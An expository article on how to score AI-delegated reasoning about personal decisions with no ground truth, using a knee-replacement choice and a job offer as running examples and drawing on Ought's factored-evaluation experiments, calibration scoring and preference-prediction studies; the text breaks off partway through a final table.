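# Scoring delegated reasoning on personal decisions that have no verifiable answer

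## Why a delegated personal decision has no answer to check against

Delegated reasoning answers a hard question by splitting it into sub-questions, giving these to separate workers (people or AI models) and combining their replies. If the question has an independently known correct answer, called the ground truth, an evaluator can test the method by comparing the final reply with it. Arithmetic problems and questions about a liquid's boiling point have a ground truth, but there is none for whether a particular patient should have an operation or a particular employee should change jobs. Some replies to these questions are plainly bad, but there is no answer key for ranking the sensible ones, so an evaluator has to score something else.

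Many people already bring these questions to AI. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. They found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), people asked what they themselves should do in about 6% of a sample of one million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. Health made up 27% of those requests and careers 26%. Anthropic added that what good AI guidance means, and how to measure it, are still open questions.

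### From splitting the task to splitting the evaluation

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, developed this form of delegation under the name "factored cognition". Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. Then each copy gets 100 assistants of her own, and so on. Ought wanted to know which problems this arrangement could solve.

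Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, described a working version in a talk for the organization in May 2018. The root question opens a workspace, where one person works on it. That person can reply directly or ask sub-questions, each of which opens a new workspace for someone else, so the workspaces form a tree. Each worker sees only their own question and the replies to any sub-questions they asked. They combine those replies into an answer and send it up one level, until the person at the root can answer the original question. Ought (2018) reported that by December 2018 each workspace also had a time budget, which the worker could use or pass to a sub-question, and some workspaces limited the number of characters going in and out.

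Ought kept each worker's view narrow because it hoped to train AI systems on recorded human thinking. This required the thinking to happen in explicit steps, with no worker carrying unrecorded background from one step to the next. Language models can now do a version of this without people. In the "factored decomposition" of *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a model writes the sub-questions and then answers each one in a new context, so it has less opportunity to rely on stray hints in the original question.

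Personal decisions were an early target of Ought's work on delegated reasoning. A mid-2019 update listed "What career should I pursue?" next to questions about climate policy and the effects of AI. In a talk that June, Stuhlmüller gave the example of someone who wears glasses and wonders whether to get laser eye surgery. One expert advises against it because the risks outweigh the benefits, while another recommends it because it pays for itself over ten years. Both answers look equally good to her. She can't just wait for the results, which may be years away and hard to interpret. She also can't check all the reasoning, because she went to the experts for help on a subject they know better than she does.

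Until March 2019, Ought ran what it called factored generation, in which participants split up the work of completing a task. It then switched to factored evaluation, in which they split up the work of judging someone else's answer. Ought gave several reasons for the switch. Where experts or trained models can already produce good answers, rebuilding those answers out of small pieces wastes effort. Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one, just as checking a finished Sudoku takes far less work than filling one in. Interesting tasks grew into enormous trees of subtasks, and the shortcuts Ought tried (letting fully informed "oracles" answer whole branches, and letting adversaries choose which branches to open) already came close to evaluation. Finally, a verdict that one answer beats another gives a model a reward to learn from in training, whereas a worked example shows it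 one instance of good behaviour.

The Sudoku comparison is weak for personal decisions because no set of rules determines whether someone should have eye surgery in the way that the rules of Sudoku determine whether a grid is right.

Ought's own experiments used questions that, like a Sudoku, had checkable answers. A judge had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about a music review and which was trying to deceive. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask at most six questions, and neither expert could misquote the review. Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably even here. The trees of sub-questions again grew large, and one ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 22 participants, without reaching an answer at the root. Still, the judge lacked only information, and anybody who read the whole review could say which expert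 was honest. Full information isn't enough in the eye surgery case, because an expert who knows everything about the procedure still has to know what the patient cares about. Stuhlmüller called that question a challenging starting point and said he hoped to work up to more subjective ones. Ought went on to build Elicit, a research assistant for reviewing scientific literature, where a reader can at least look up the papers.

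### The knee and the job

Take a 62-year-old woman with osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, in one knee. Walking hurts, and she asks an AI system whether to have the knee replaced. A system that delegates might build this tree:

- **Root: Should I have my knee replaced?**
  - **Options:** What could she do instead, including nothing?
  - **Surgery:** What is likely to happen if she has the operation?
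    - How much pain do patients like her report a year later?
    - How common are serious complications?
  - **No surgery:** What is likely to happen if she doesn't?
    - How much do exercise and weight loss reduce the pain?
    - How fast does a knee like hers get worse?
  - **Priorities:** What matters most to her?
    - What does the knee keep her from doing?
    - How does she weigh probable relief against a small chance of serious harm?
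  - **Combining step:** Given all these replies, which option suits her best?

Clinicians' own tools for this decision have similar parts. ARMA's *New patient decision aid on knee osteoarthritis for primary care* describes an English aid that covers self-management, medicines, injections, surgery and doing nothing. In Versus Arthritis' *Making decisions with my healthcare professional*, patients circle what they most want help with from a list that includes sleep, mobility, family and friends, and work and finance.

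A man is offered a better-paid job in another city and asks whether to accept it. His tree has branches for pay and rent, the new employer's prospects, what would happen if he stayed, and how much he minds leaving his friends. It has the same structure as the knee tree, but there is less evidence for its factual branches because nobody has tracked a large number of people making the same move.

### Where the answer key goes missing

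Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, study when a person should let an AI decide for her, and they treat the accuracy of the AI's beliefs separately from the match between its values and hers. Their framework rests on expected utility, which also helps to sort the tree. Write $\omega$ for a way the world might turn out, $P(\omega)$ for its probability, $a(\omega)$ for what happens to the person if she takes option $a$ and the world turns out that way, and $u$ for how good that result is by her own lights. The value of the option before anyone knows the result is

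$$EU(a)=\sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\,u(a(\omega)).$$

The branches on surgery and no surgery supply the probabilities and the possible results, and the branch on priorities supplies $u$. The combining step weighs these and picks an option. Hardly anyone decides on knee surgery by writing down such numbers, but the formula shows that several parts of the decision lack a ground truth, for different reasons.

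**Results come late.** Lützner, Schubert and colleagues (2025), in *Anterior knee pain is a relevant cause for dissatisfaction*, followed up 1,371 knee replacements after an average of almost ten years, by which time 201 of the patients had died. An evaluator who waited that long to score an AI's advice would be scoring a system no longer in use. This patient's result isn't available yet, but earlier patients' results are, so most of the surgery branch can still be checked. For example, the Alberta Bone and Joint Health Institute's *Patient Decision Making Tool for Knee OA* contains the line "All or almost all pain is gone within 6 months after surgery", followed by the milder statement that most people have much less pain. A worker who passed on only the first line could be challenged with a Danish national survey, *Chronic pain after primary total and medial unicompartmental knee arthroplasty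 for osteoarthritis* (2025), in which 25% of patients had moderate to severe pain a year after a total knee replacement.

**Sound advice can be followed by a bad outcome.** Suppose 100 women with the same knee and the same priorities are all advised to operate, and the advice is sound for every one of them. At the Danish rate, about 25 would still be in moderate to severe pain a year later. An evaluator who scored the advice by each woman's pain would pass it about 75 times and fail it about 25 times, though the advice was the same. Psychologists call this error outcome bias. Not all of the variation is luck, however. *A clinical risk score enables early prediction of dissatisfaction* found that the 16% of patients who were dissatisfied after a year had been younger and heavier on average than the rest. A careful worker could have taken age and weight into account, but the dissatisfied patients'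 knee symptom scores before the operation did not differ significantly from those of the satisfied patients.

**Nobody observes the outcome of the option not taken.** If the woman has the knee operation, how she would have done without it can only be estimated. Researchers can compare average outcomes by randomly assigning similar patients to surgery or exercise, but they can't make that comparison for one woman's knee. In the Danish survey, 86% of patients with a total replacement said they would have the surgery again, but each of them could only imagine how their knee would have been without it. The man with the job offer doesn't even have group averages to consult. Research on AI advice has the same problem. Anthropic noted that it could not tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

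**The right answer depends on the person's values.** Suppose two women have the same knee problem and the same probabilities for each outcome. One wants to walk in the mountains again. The other looks after a sick husband and dreads weeks of recovery more than the pain. Surgery may be right for one and wrong for the other, and no further medical fact would make the right answer the same for both. A decision like this is called preference-sensitive, because it has more than one reasonable option and the best one depends on what the person values. Herrmann and colleagues prove that handing over every possible decision to an agent makes sense only if its values match one's own almost perfectly, but handing over particular kinds of decision can make sense despite a considerable mismatch if the agent knows enough more. For the tree, this suggests that a worker with odd values is less of a risk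 to the patient when it looks up complication rates than when it does the combining.

**Values can change.** The man may turn down the job because he wants to stay near his friends. If he had moved, he might have made new friends within two years and come to care more about the work. The formula allows only one $u$, but he would have one before the move and another after it, and moving may be right under one and wrong under the other. The decision itself may cause this change. An evaluator can deal with late results by waiting, but waiting makes this problem worse because it gives the man's values more time to change.

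For the knee, this leaves the following parts open to checking.

| Part of the tree | What an evaluator can check now | What has no answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Whether the list leaves out a standard treatment | Very little |
| Surgery | Figures for similar patients | Her own result, which comes late and depends partly on luck |
| No surgery | Figures for patients who exercised or waited | Her own result, which nobody will see if she has the operation |
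| Priorities | Whether the worker recorded what she said | Whether she will still hold these priorities in five years |
| Combining step | Whether the advice follows from the replies and ignores none of them | Whether the advice is right for her |

### Four things to score

An evaluator without an answer key can still score four things. The first is the answer, meaning the recommendation given to the person deciding, which should be safe, factually accurate and clear. The second is the reasoning, meaning the tree and everything in it. It can be poor even when the recommendation is sensible, as when a worker gets the complication rate badly wrong and the error happens not to matter. The third is the effect on her choice, which includes whether the advice changed what she did and whether she chose with a better understanding of the options and in line with what matters to her (values concordance).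 The fourth is the later outcome, such as the state of her knee and how she feels about the decision a year later.

Advice can be safe and widely followed without bringing a lasting benefit. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to a 20-minute conversation with the language model GPT-4o, either about a problem with health, work or relationships or, in the control group, about hobbies. An automatic grader screened every message for harmful advice, and after manually reviewing the flagged ones, the researchers put the share of potentially harmful messages at 0.09%. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. That figure needs care as a measure of influence, because 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following advice. The well-being of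 those who had discussed a problem was no better than that of the control group.

Whichever object the evaluator picks, the score needs two properties. One is reliability, the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, for instance when a second rater marks the same reply. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined a large set of AI replies to health questions, which physicians had marked against written criteria. The physicians, usually two per case, disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Removing the strict or lenient markers would hardly reduce the disagreement, because differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the marks.

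Validity is the degree to which a score measures what the evaluator takes it to measure. *What proportion of people have long-term pain after total hip or knee* distinguishes pain from satisfaction after a joint replacement, since satisfaction involves more than pain relief. In the Danish figures, 25% of total knee replacements failed if failure means moderate to severe pain, 18% if it means the patient was not satisfied, and 14% if it means the patient would not say yes to the surgery again. An evaluator could measure any of these reliably and still measure the wrong one. A grading program that awarded a point for every surgical risk a reply mentions would be more reliable than any physician, but it would give the highest marks to the reply that listed the most risks, even if the patient cared about none of them.

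## Scoring the facts, the personal values and the step that combines them

An evaluator can check the figures in the knee tree against other patients' records, the account of the patient's priorities against what she says, and the advice against the replies it combines. Each check needs its own score.

### Scoring a probability

The standard score for a stated probability is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A worker who says the patient has an 80% chance of pain relief scores 0.04 if the pain goes away and 0.64 if it doesn't. Because much of any single score is luck, an evaluator asks the worker for a probability for each of many past patients, with their results hidden, and averages the scores.

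Suppose the worker gives the probability $p$ to a group of patients, and the event happens to a fraction $q$ of them. The average score for the group is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. It is zero only when $p=q$, so a worker gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. The worker is calibrated if $p$ and $q$ match at every probability the worker uses, so that, for example, 80% of the patients given an 80% chance of relief get it. The term $q(1-q)$ remains however honest the worker is, because it reflects differences between patients that the worker can't foresee.

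At the Danish rate of 25%, a worker who gave every patient a 75% chance of avoiding moderate to severe pain a year after surgery would average a score of 0.1875, and one who said 95% would average 0.2275. The overconfident worker gets the better score on the three in four patients who avoid that pain. The expected gap between the two averages reaches twice its standard error only after about 75 patients, so an evaluator who scores a handful of cases may well reward the overconfident one.

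Records like these don't exist for the man with the job offer. But an evaluator could ask the system to make dated forecasts for many users, such as whether a new employer will cut staff within a year, and score them when the year is up.

### Why a correct rate may not fit this patient

The worker who says 75% to everybody is calibrated on the Danish figures but gives no patient any information about her own knee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the patients have a 90% chance of avoiding serious pain and the other half have a 60% chance. A worker who can tell the two halves apart averages a Brier score of 0.165, which is better than the 0.1875 for saying 75% to everybody because lower scores are better. A worker can therefore improve their score by finding differences between patients, provided the test cases describe those differences.

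But she belongs to many groups, and no rule determines which is the correct one. Women of 62, people of her weight and her surgeon's patients each have their own rate. The more of these groups an evaluator requires patients to belong to, the fewer patients are left to calculate a rate from.

A true figure can also mislead if a worker applies it to a different group. In *Medical decision analysis for personalized oncology at the patient bedside*, Casali, Licitra and colleagues (2026) give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of cancer relapse by a fifth. It lowers a 50% risk by ten percentage points, but a 5% risk by only one. Even this calculation assumes that the drug cuts risk by the same proportion in both cases, which they call far from a given.

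Some tools already make individual predictions for knee surgery. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) tested a decision aid whose prediction model was trained on data from more than 700,000 people who had had a knee replacement. The model uses age, weight, smoking, other illnesses, mental health and the current state of the knee. Its area under the ROC curve for predicting benefit was 0.77, which means that, given a random patient who benefited and a random patient who didn't, it gives the higher probability to the one who benefited 77% of the time. For complications the figure was 0.72. These figures measure how well the model ranks patients, not calibration, so halving every probability would leave both unchanged but make the predictions badly wrong. And since everyone in the training data had the operation, the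 model can't predict what would happen without surgery.

### Scoring the account of her values

The simplest way to check a worker's account of the patient's priorities is to show it to her, but this is a weak test because people may agree with any sympathetic description of themselves. In a stronger test, the system first makes a prediction, such as how she will rank pain relief, recovery time and surgical risk, or which of two imaginary treatments she will choose. She then answers without seeing the prediction.

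Researchers have many ways of drawing out such answers, called values clarification methods. She can divide a budget of points among the things she cares about, rank them, or choose repeatedly between made-up treatments. In the standard gamble, she says what risk of death she would accept to avoid a lasting problem. If she would accept a risk of up to 10%, living with the problem has a utility of 0.9 for her, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) pooled randomized trials of such exercises. The exercises led to about four fewer choices per hundred that conflicted with the person's values, compared with no exercise or simply encouraging people to think about their values. Methods that used a model to calculate from a person's ratings how well each option suited them did best.

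The evaluator should ask her again some weeks later. If her answer changes, a system that matched the first one perfectly will not match the second, so her own consistency limits the score any system can reach. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes comparing accuracy with this limit in research on digital twins, here meaning language models that imitate a particular person from that person's earlier answers. One set of twins predicted new answers with 71.7% accuracy, which was 87.7% of people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers, so people matched themselves only about 82% of the time. Wishes about end-of-life care also change, in about 30% of patients according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

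A high percentage can also come from knowing what most people want. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked people and their digital twins new questions from 19 studies. Each twin was a model given one person's answers to over 500 earlier questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins averaged 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with only demographic facts such as age, sex and income, and 0.734 with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. The earlier answers did help the model somewhat in telling people apart, raising the correlation between its answers and the person's from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197, which is still low. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where a low average error often meant that the model had stayed close to the typical answer.

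An evaluator who scores a system's account of this patient should therefore compare it with an account written for a typical woman of 62 with a bad knee. If both match her equally well, the system has learned nothing specific to her.

### Predicting which treatment a person would choose

Several groups have tested this kind of prediction on medical choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4 on the choices of 50 synthetic patients, which they had generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each choice was between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 choices from each patient, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of 20 further choices. In an experiment that varied the number of examples, its accuracy was 53% after five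 choices, barely above chance, and 64% after ten, with little gain beyond that.

Accuracy was higher for kidney transplants. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used 605 synthetic patients who chose between kidneys that differed in waiting time and in how long they would work. GPT-4 predicted their choices correctly 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. The high accuracy after a single choice suggests that much of it came from what most patients want. The researchers also drew a set of preference weights for each synthetic patient, so GPT-4 had a definite preference to find, which a real patient may not have.

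Prediction from real people's answers has reached a similar level. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all the models did better than the participants' partners. Relatives are a modest benchmark, however. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of how well the people who would decide for a patient could predict the patient's wishes. Median agreement was 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

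Most of this work on predicting patients' preferences is meant to help when patients can no longer speak for themselves, so nobody can confirm the predictions. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) favour building such predictors. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, they propose testing them on people who can still answer, by comparing the predictions with the choices those people make in imagined scenarios. They accept that this doesn't settle what an incapacitated patient would have wanted.

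The woman with the bad knee can be asked what she wants, so an objection by Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, is especially strong in her case. Marchegiani argues that if a patient's records show what she wants, someone can read them, and if they don't, the predictor relies on what similar people want. A delegated system faces the same choice whenever it fills in the priorities branch from a two-line message. An evaluator can mark each priority in that branch as stated by the patient or guessed by the worker.

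### Scoring the combining step

Suppose the workers have replied and the patient has rated each possible result between 0 and 1. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Option and result | Probability | Utility to her | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery: the pain mostly goes | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.720 |
| Surgery: the pain stays | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.085 |
| Surgery: serious complication | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
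| **Surgery, total** | 1.00 | | **0.811** |
| No surgery: exercise and weight loss ease the pain | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.255 |
| No surgery: the pain stays | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.455 |
| **No surgery, total** | 1.00 | | **0.710** |

She rates continued pain lower after surgery than without it because she would have gone through the operation for nothing. Surgery has the higher expected utility, so a combining step that recommends it gets full marks. A step that recommends exercise either contains a mistake or uses something that isn't in the replies.

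The second woman, who looks after a sick husband, has the same probabilities and ratings, but she minds the operation and the weeks of recovery enough to subtract 0.12 from every result that involves surgery. Her total for surgery falls to 0.691, below the 0.710 for no surgery, so the advice reverses. The recommendation against surgery deserves full marks for her, as the recommendation for surgery did for the first woman. An evaluator with a single model answer for "62-year-old with knee osteoarthritis" would mark one of the two recommendations wrong.

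Sensitivity analysis shows how firm each recommendation is, which the totals alone do not, by changing one number at a time to see when the advice flips. If the complication rate stays at 3%, surgery is the better option for the first woman when the chance of relief is above about 55%, and for the second when it is above about 85%. The workers' figure is 80%, so an error of 20 points would not change the first woman's advice, but an error of five points could make the second woman's advice wrong. The complication rate matters much less. With the chance of relief held at 80%, surgery would still be better for the first woman even if every operation that failed to relieve pain ended in a serious complication, and it would still be worse for the second even if complications never happened.

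The same test applies to the ratings. The second woman rates continued pain without surgery at 0.65. If she rated it 0.62 a few weeks later, surgery would become the better option. The first woman would have to raise her rating to about 0.79 before the advice to her changed. A good reply to the second woman should therefore add that the decision is close and explain what would change it, and an evaluator can give marks for that.

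Analysts can also vary all the probabilities and utilities at once. In the Monte Carlo analysis that Casali and colleagues describe, a computer draws each one at random from its plausible range, works out the best option and repeats this many times. An option that comes out best in 70% of the runs is a less secure recommendation than one that does so in nearly all of them. This percentage depends on the ranges the analyst chose, so an evaluator has to check those too.

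### How language models handle the combining step

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, scored a simpler version of this step, in which a model either acts or holds back. Acting needlessly has a cost $c_{FP}$, and failing to act when action was needed has a cost $c_{FN}$. If the probability that action is needed is $p$, the expected cost of acting is $(1-p)c_{FP}$ and that of holding back is $p\,c_{FN}$. Acting is therefore right whenever

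$$p\ge\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

In one case, a college can offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the chance of dropping out is at least 9.1%. The researchers first asked each model for the probability alone. In a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence and the costs, and asked for a probability and a decision. This lets them score the decision against the model's own probability, whether or not that probability is accurate.

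The researchers tested six models small enough to run on an organization's own computers. When the models answered without working through the problem first, between a quarter and half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Their probabilities also shifted when the researchers introduced the costs, although the evidence hadn't changed. A delegated system can guard against this shift by not showing the patient's fears to the worker who estimates the risks, but the worker who combines the replies has to see both the fears and the estimates.

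Larger models give more consistent answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including kidney disease screening. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. For the most capable models, a single number representing the model's degree of belief predicted most of its other answers well, and the model's stated probability was a fairly good measure of that number. This supports scoring such models on the probabilities they state.

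Using someone else's priorities appears to be harder. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the diagnostic decisions of GPT-5 and two other models to infer how heavily each weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. All three models had trouble describing the weights they had used and adopting weights the researchers gave them.

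Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this with patients' own statements. Four models each advised on one cancer case and one heart case, with and without a sentence stating the patient's values, such as putting quality of life above length of life. Whenever this sentence was added, the models reported taking the patient's values into account. Yet when they rated how aggressive the treatment was on a five-point scale, their ratings moved on average by only 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. Depending on the model, the ratings moved in the expected direction in 62.5% to 100% of the cases where Basu had predicted one.

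With only two cases and one run of each, this is a pilot. A small shift may also be appropriate. If the first woman said she minded the operation a little, enough to subtract 0.05, surgery would still be the better option and the advice should stay the same. An evaluator can only tell whether unchanged advice is correct or neglects her values by working out how much she would have to mind before surgery stopped being the better option. Still, Basu's result is a good reason to give no marks for a sentence acknowledging the patient's values.

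This step is easier to check if the model writes out the decision as an explicit calculation. In *UtilityMax Prompting* (2026), the prompt contains a formula for the goal, and the model estimates each quantity separately before the formula combines them. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) automates an older method that compares criteria in pairs and checks how consistent the comparisons are. For example, if pain relief matters twice as much as recovery time, and recovery time matters three times as much as cost, then pain relief should matter about six times as much as cost.

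A model can pass that check with priorities that aren't the patient's, so the weights in a personal decision have to come from the person making it. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) warns that agreement between several models doesn't guarantee the right priorities either, because models playing different people in simulated debates tend to drift back to their own default positions.

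Training helps with the calculation. After Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues trained their small models on worked examples, the three strongest misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases presented in a familiar way, though they did worse when the costs took an unfamiliar form. The overall results were best when one model checked whether any cost was missing and another made the decision. For five of the six models, this arrangement gave the right response in 88% to 99% of cases.

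### Whether there are utilities to measure

All of this assumes that the second woman has a rating for continued pain that a question can bring out, which many psychologists doubt. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began publishing in the 1970s, people often chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, and then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. There is no more reason to call one answer their real preference than the other. These psychologists think people construct their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. The 0.65 may not have existed until someone asked for it, and a different question might have produced 0.55. If she gives the same answer some weeks later, she may just be remembering what she said.

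Decision analysts can accept most of this and still defend the method. The exercise is meant to help her form a view, so they don't need to find a number that was already in her head. They can ask in more than one way, show her where her answers conflict and let her revise them. Witteman and colleagues describe values clarification as sorting out what matters, and add that it need not end in a fully rational choice. Analysts also rarely need an exact figure. The first woman could rate continued pain at 0.50 or at 0.75 and surgery would still come out ahead.

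The reply is convincing for her but much less so for the second woman, whose advice depends on the difference between 0.62 and 0.65. No questionnaire can measure a person's feelings that finely, even if there is something to measure. The trial evidence doesn't settle this either, because researchers judge whether a choice fits a person's values by asking her about those values, and her answers may be constructed too.

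Casali and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids the problem by leaving out the utilities. The tree then shows her the probability of each result under each option, and she weighs the results herself. An evaluator can still score the probabilities but no longer has a recommendation to check.

### The sub-question nobody asked

If no worker had asked the second woman how she felt about the operation and the recovery, the tree would have returned 0.811 for surgery and 0.710 for no surgery and recommended the operation. That would be the wrong advice for her, but every part would still get full marks, because the probabilities would be calibrated, her other ratings would be recorded accurately, and the recommendation would follow from both.

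Coverage is the extent to which a tree of sub-questions includes all the ones that matter to the decision. Scoring the parts can't detect an omission, because a missing part has no score. Casali and colleagues require a decision tree to include every option the clinician can reasonably conceive of, but the tree will still omit any option the clinician doesn't think of.

Models are poor at noticing missing information unless they are trained to. In half of their cases, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The untrained small models, answering directly, correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of all cases. Training raised this to at least 85%. The task was easier than the real one because there were only two costs to look for and the researchers knew which they had removed, whereas nobody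 has a list of everything that might matter to the woman with the sick husband.

An evaluator can borrow a partial list of criteria from existing decision aids. The aid that Jayakumar and colleagues tested covers how much lasting pain relief the patient wants, whether she is ready to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk she accepts. A tree that leaves out any of these is clearly incomplete, but the list itself omits who would look after her husband. *CritLens* (2026) has the user go through a model's list of criteria, add what is missing and delete what the model made up. That helps if the user knows what is missing, which is more likely for her home life than for a treatment she has never heard of.

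Sensitivity analysis is a better test than counting sub-questions, which would let a system raise its score by adding trivial ones. The first woman's totals differ by 0.101, so a new sub-question matters to her only if some plausible answer could change that difference by at least as much. The colour of the hospital walls fails this test, but the care of a dependent husband may well pass it. For the man with the job offer, a question that passes might be whether his partner could find work in the new city. However, an evaluator can only test questions that somebody has thought of.

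## Judging one step at a time, and errors that arise between steps

Many steps in a tree are arguments in words, which can't be graded with a Brier score. A worker might write that the woman with the bad knee should recover well because she is fit for her age, or that her husband's illness counts against an operation this year. Somebody has to judge whether each conclusion follows from the replies beneath it. Trees can grow too long for one person to read, so factored evaluation gives each judge a single step. The evaluator then has to combine the verdicts into a score for the whole argument.

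### Ought's film-review experiment

Ought tested this with human judges and published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. For each of 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert, an expert wrote a claim about the review. The expert had to be at least 90% confident either that the claim was true or that it was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a claim tree, in which subclaims supported the main claim and quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

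For each judgment, a participant saw one step without the review or the rest of the tree. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was. For comparison with the full trees (depth 2), Ought also collected judgments on the bare claims (depth 0) and on claims supported directly by quotations (depth 1).

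Ought combined the estimates with a weakest-link rule: a tree passed only if every step passed. A step passed if a chosen percentile of its judges' estimates was above a chosen threshold. For example, if the judges' estimates are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails a threshold of 50%.

Ought analysed the 49 trees that had at least four judgments for every step. These trees had 2,722 judgments in total, and 24 had true main claims while 25 had false ones. As a baseline, participants judged the claims without the trees. The median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and participants who had to guess got only 20 of the 51 original claims right, so they knew nothing useful beforehand. On the depth-2 trees, which averaged 4.2 steps, the best setting passed ten true claims and one false one, for a precision of 0.91 (the share of passed claims that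 were true), a recall of 0.42 (the share of true claims that passed) and an accuracy of 0.69. Calling every claim false would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

The precision is less impressive than it looks because Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data. The same tuning gave the bare claims a precision of 1.0, with a setting so strict that only two claims passed, both of which happened to be true. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the depth-2 trees had a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.59. The experiment also did not establish that depth 2 was better than depth 1, so it is no evidence that splitting an argument further helps.

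Ought called the experiment exploratory and hoped to show later that accuracy improves with depth. Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented there that the results did not seem very conclusive, and could find nothing more recent.

### Why false claims passed and true ones failed

At the 50% threshold, Ought counted nine false claims that passed, although a precision of 0.60 implies eight. In eight of the nine, judges didn't notice that evidence was missing. One of these claims was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. Together these seem to imply the claim, but the reviewer wanted people to see the film's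 artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and the expert couldn't quote something the review doesn't contain.

Other quotations were misleading out of context. The words "kids" and "brats" made a group of activists sound like high-school students, when the reviewer meant immature adults. The clues to their real age were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could include them all.

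Twelve true claims failed. The experts' mistakes in choosing claims and building trees contributed to eight of these failures, and in six cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review describes a run of small humiliations in a character's life, ending with a stranger who spoils the plot of the novel she is reading. The whole paragraph conveys that the film is good, but each sentence on its own conveys hardly any of that.

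### The arithmetic of the weakest link

Suppose a judge passes a sound step with probability 0.9, independently of the other judges. A sound tree with $s$ steps then passes with probability $0.9^s$. For ten steps this is 35%, so about two in three sound trees fail. To pass 90% of sound ten-step trees, judges would have to pass each sound step about 99% of the time.

The knee tree has eleven steps below the root, including the combining step, and would pass 31% of the time. If the system merged them into three large steps and the judges were just as lenient with those, it would pass 73% of the time. A system can therefore raise its score by putting more into each step, which makes the steps harder to judge. An evaluator should only compare scores between trees with a similar number of steps.

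Length mainly lowers recall and has less effect on precision. If an unsound tree contains exactly one bad step, and a judge passes that step with probability $b$, the tree passes with probability $b\times0.9^{s-1}$. Sound trees are therefore $0.9/b$ times as likely to pass as unsound ones, whatever the length. If $b$ is 0.4 and half of all trees are sound, 69% of the trees that pass are sound, whether they have three steps or thirty.

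### When more judges help

Using several judges per step can restore much of the lost recall. The table compares one judge per step with a majority vote of five for ten-step trees, assuming all judges err independently.

| Ten-step tree | Passes with one judge per step | Passes with a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Every step sound | 35% | 92% |
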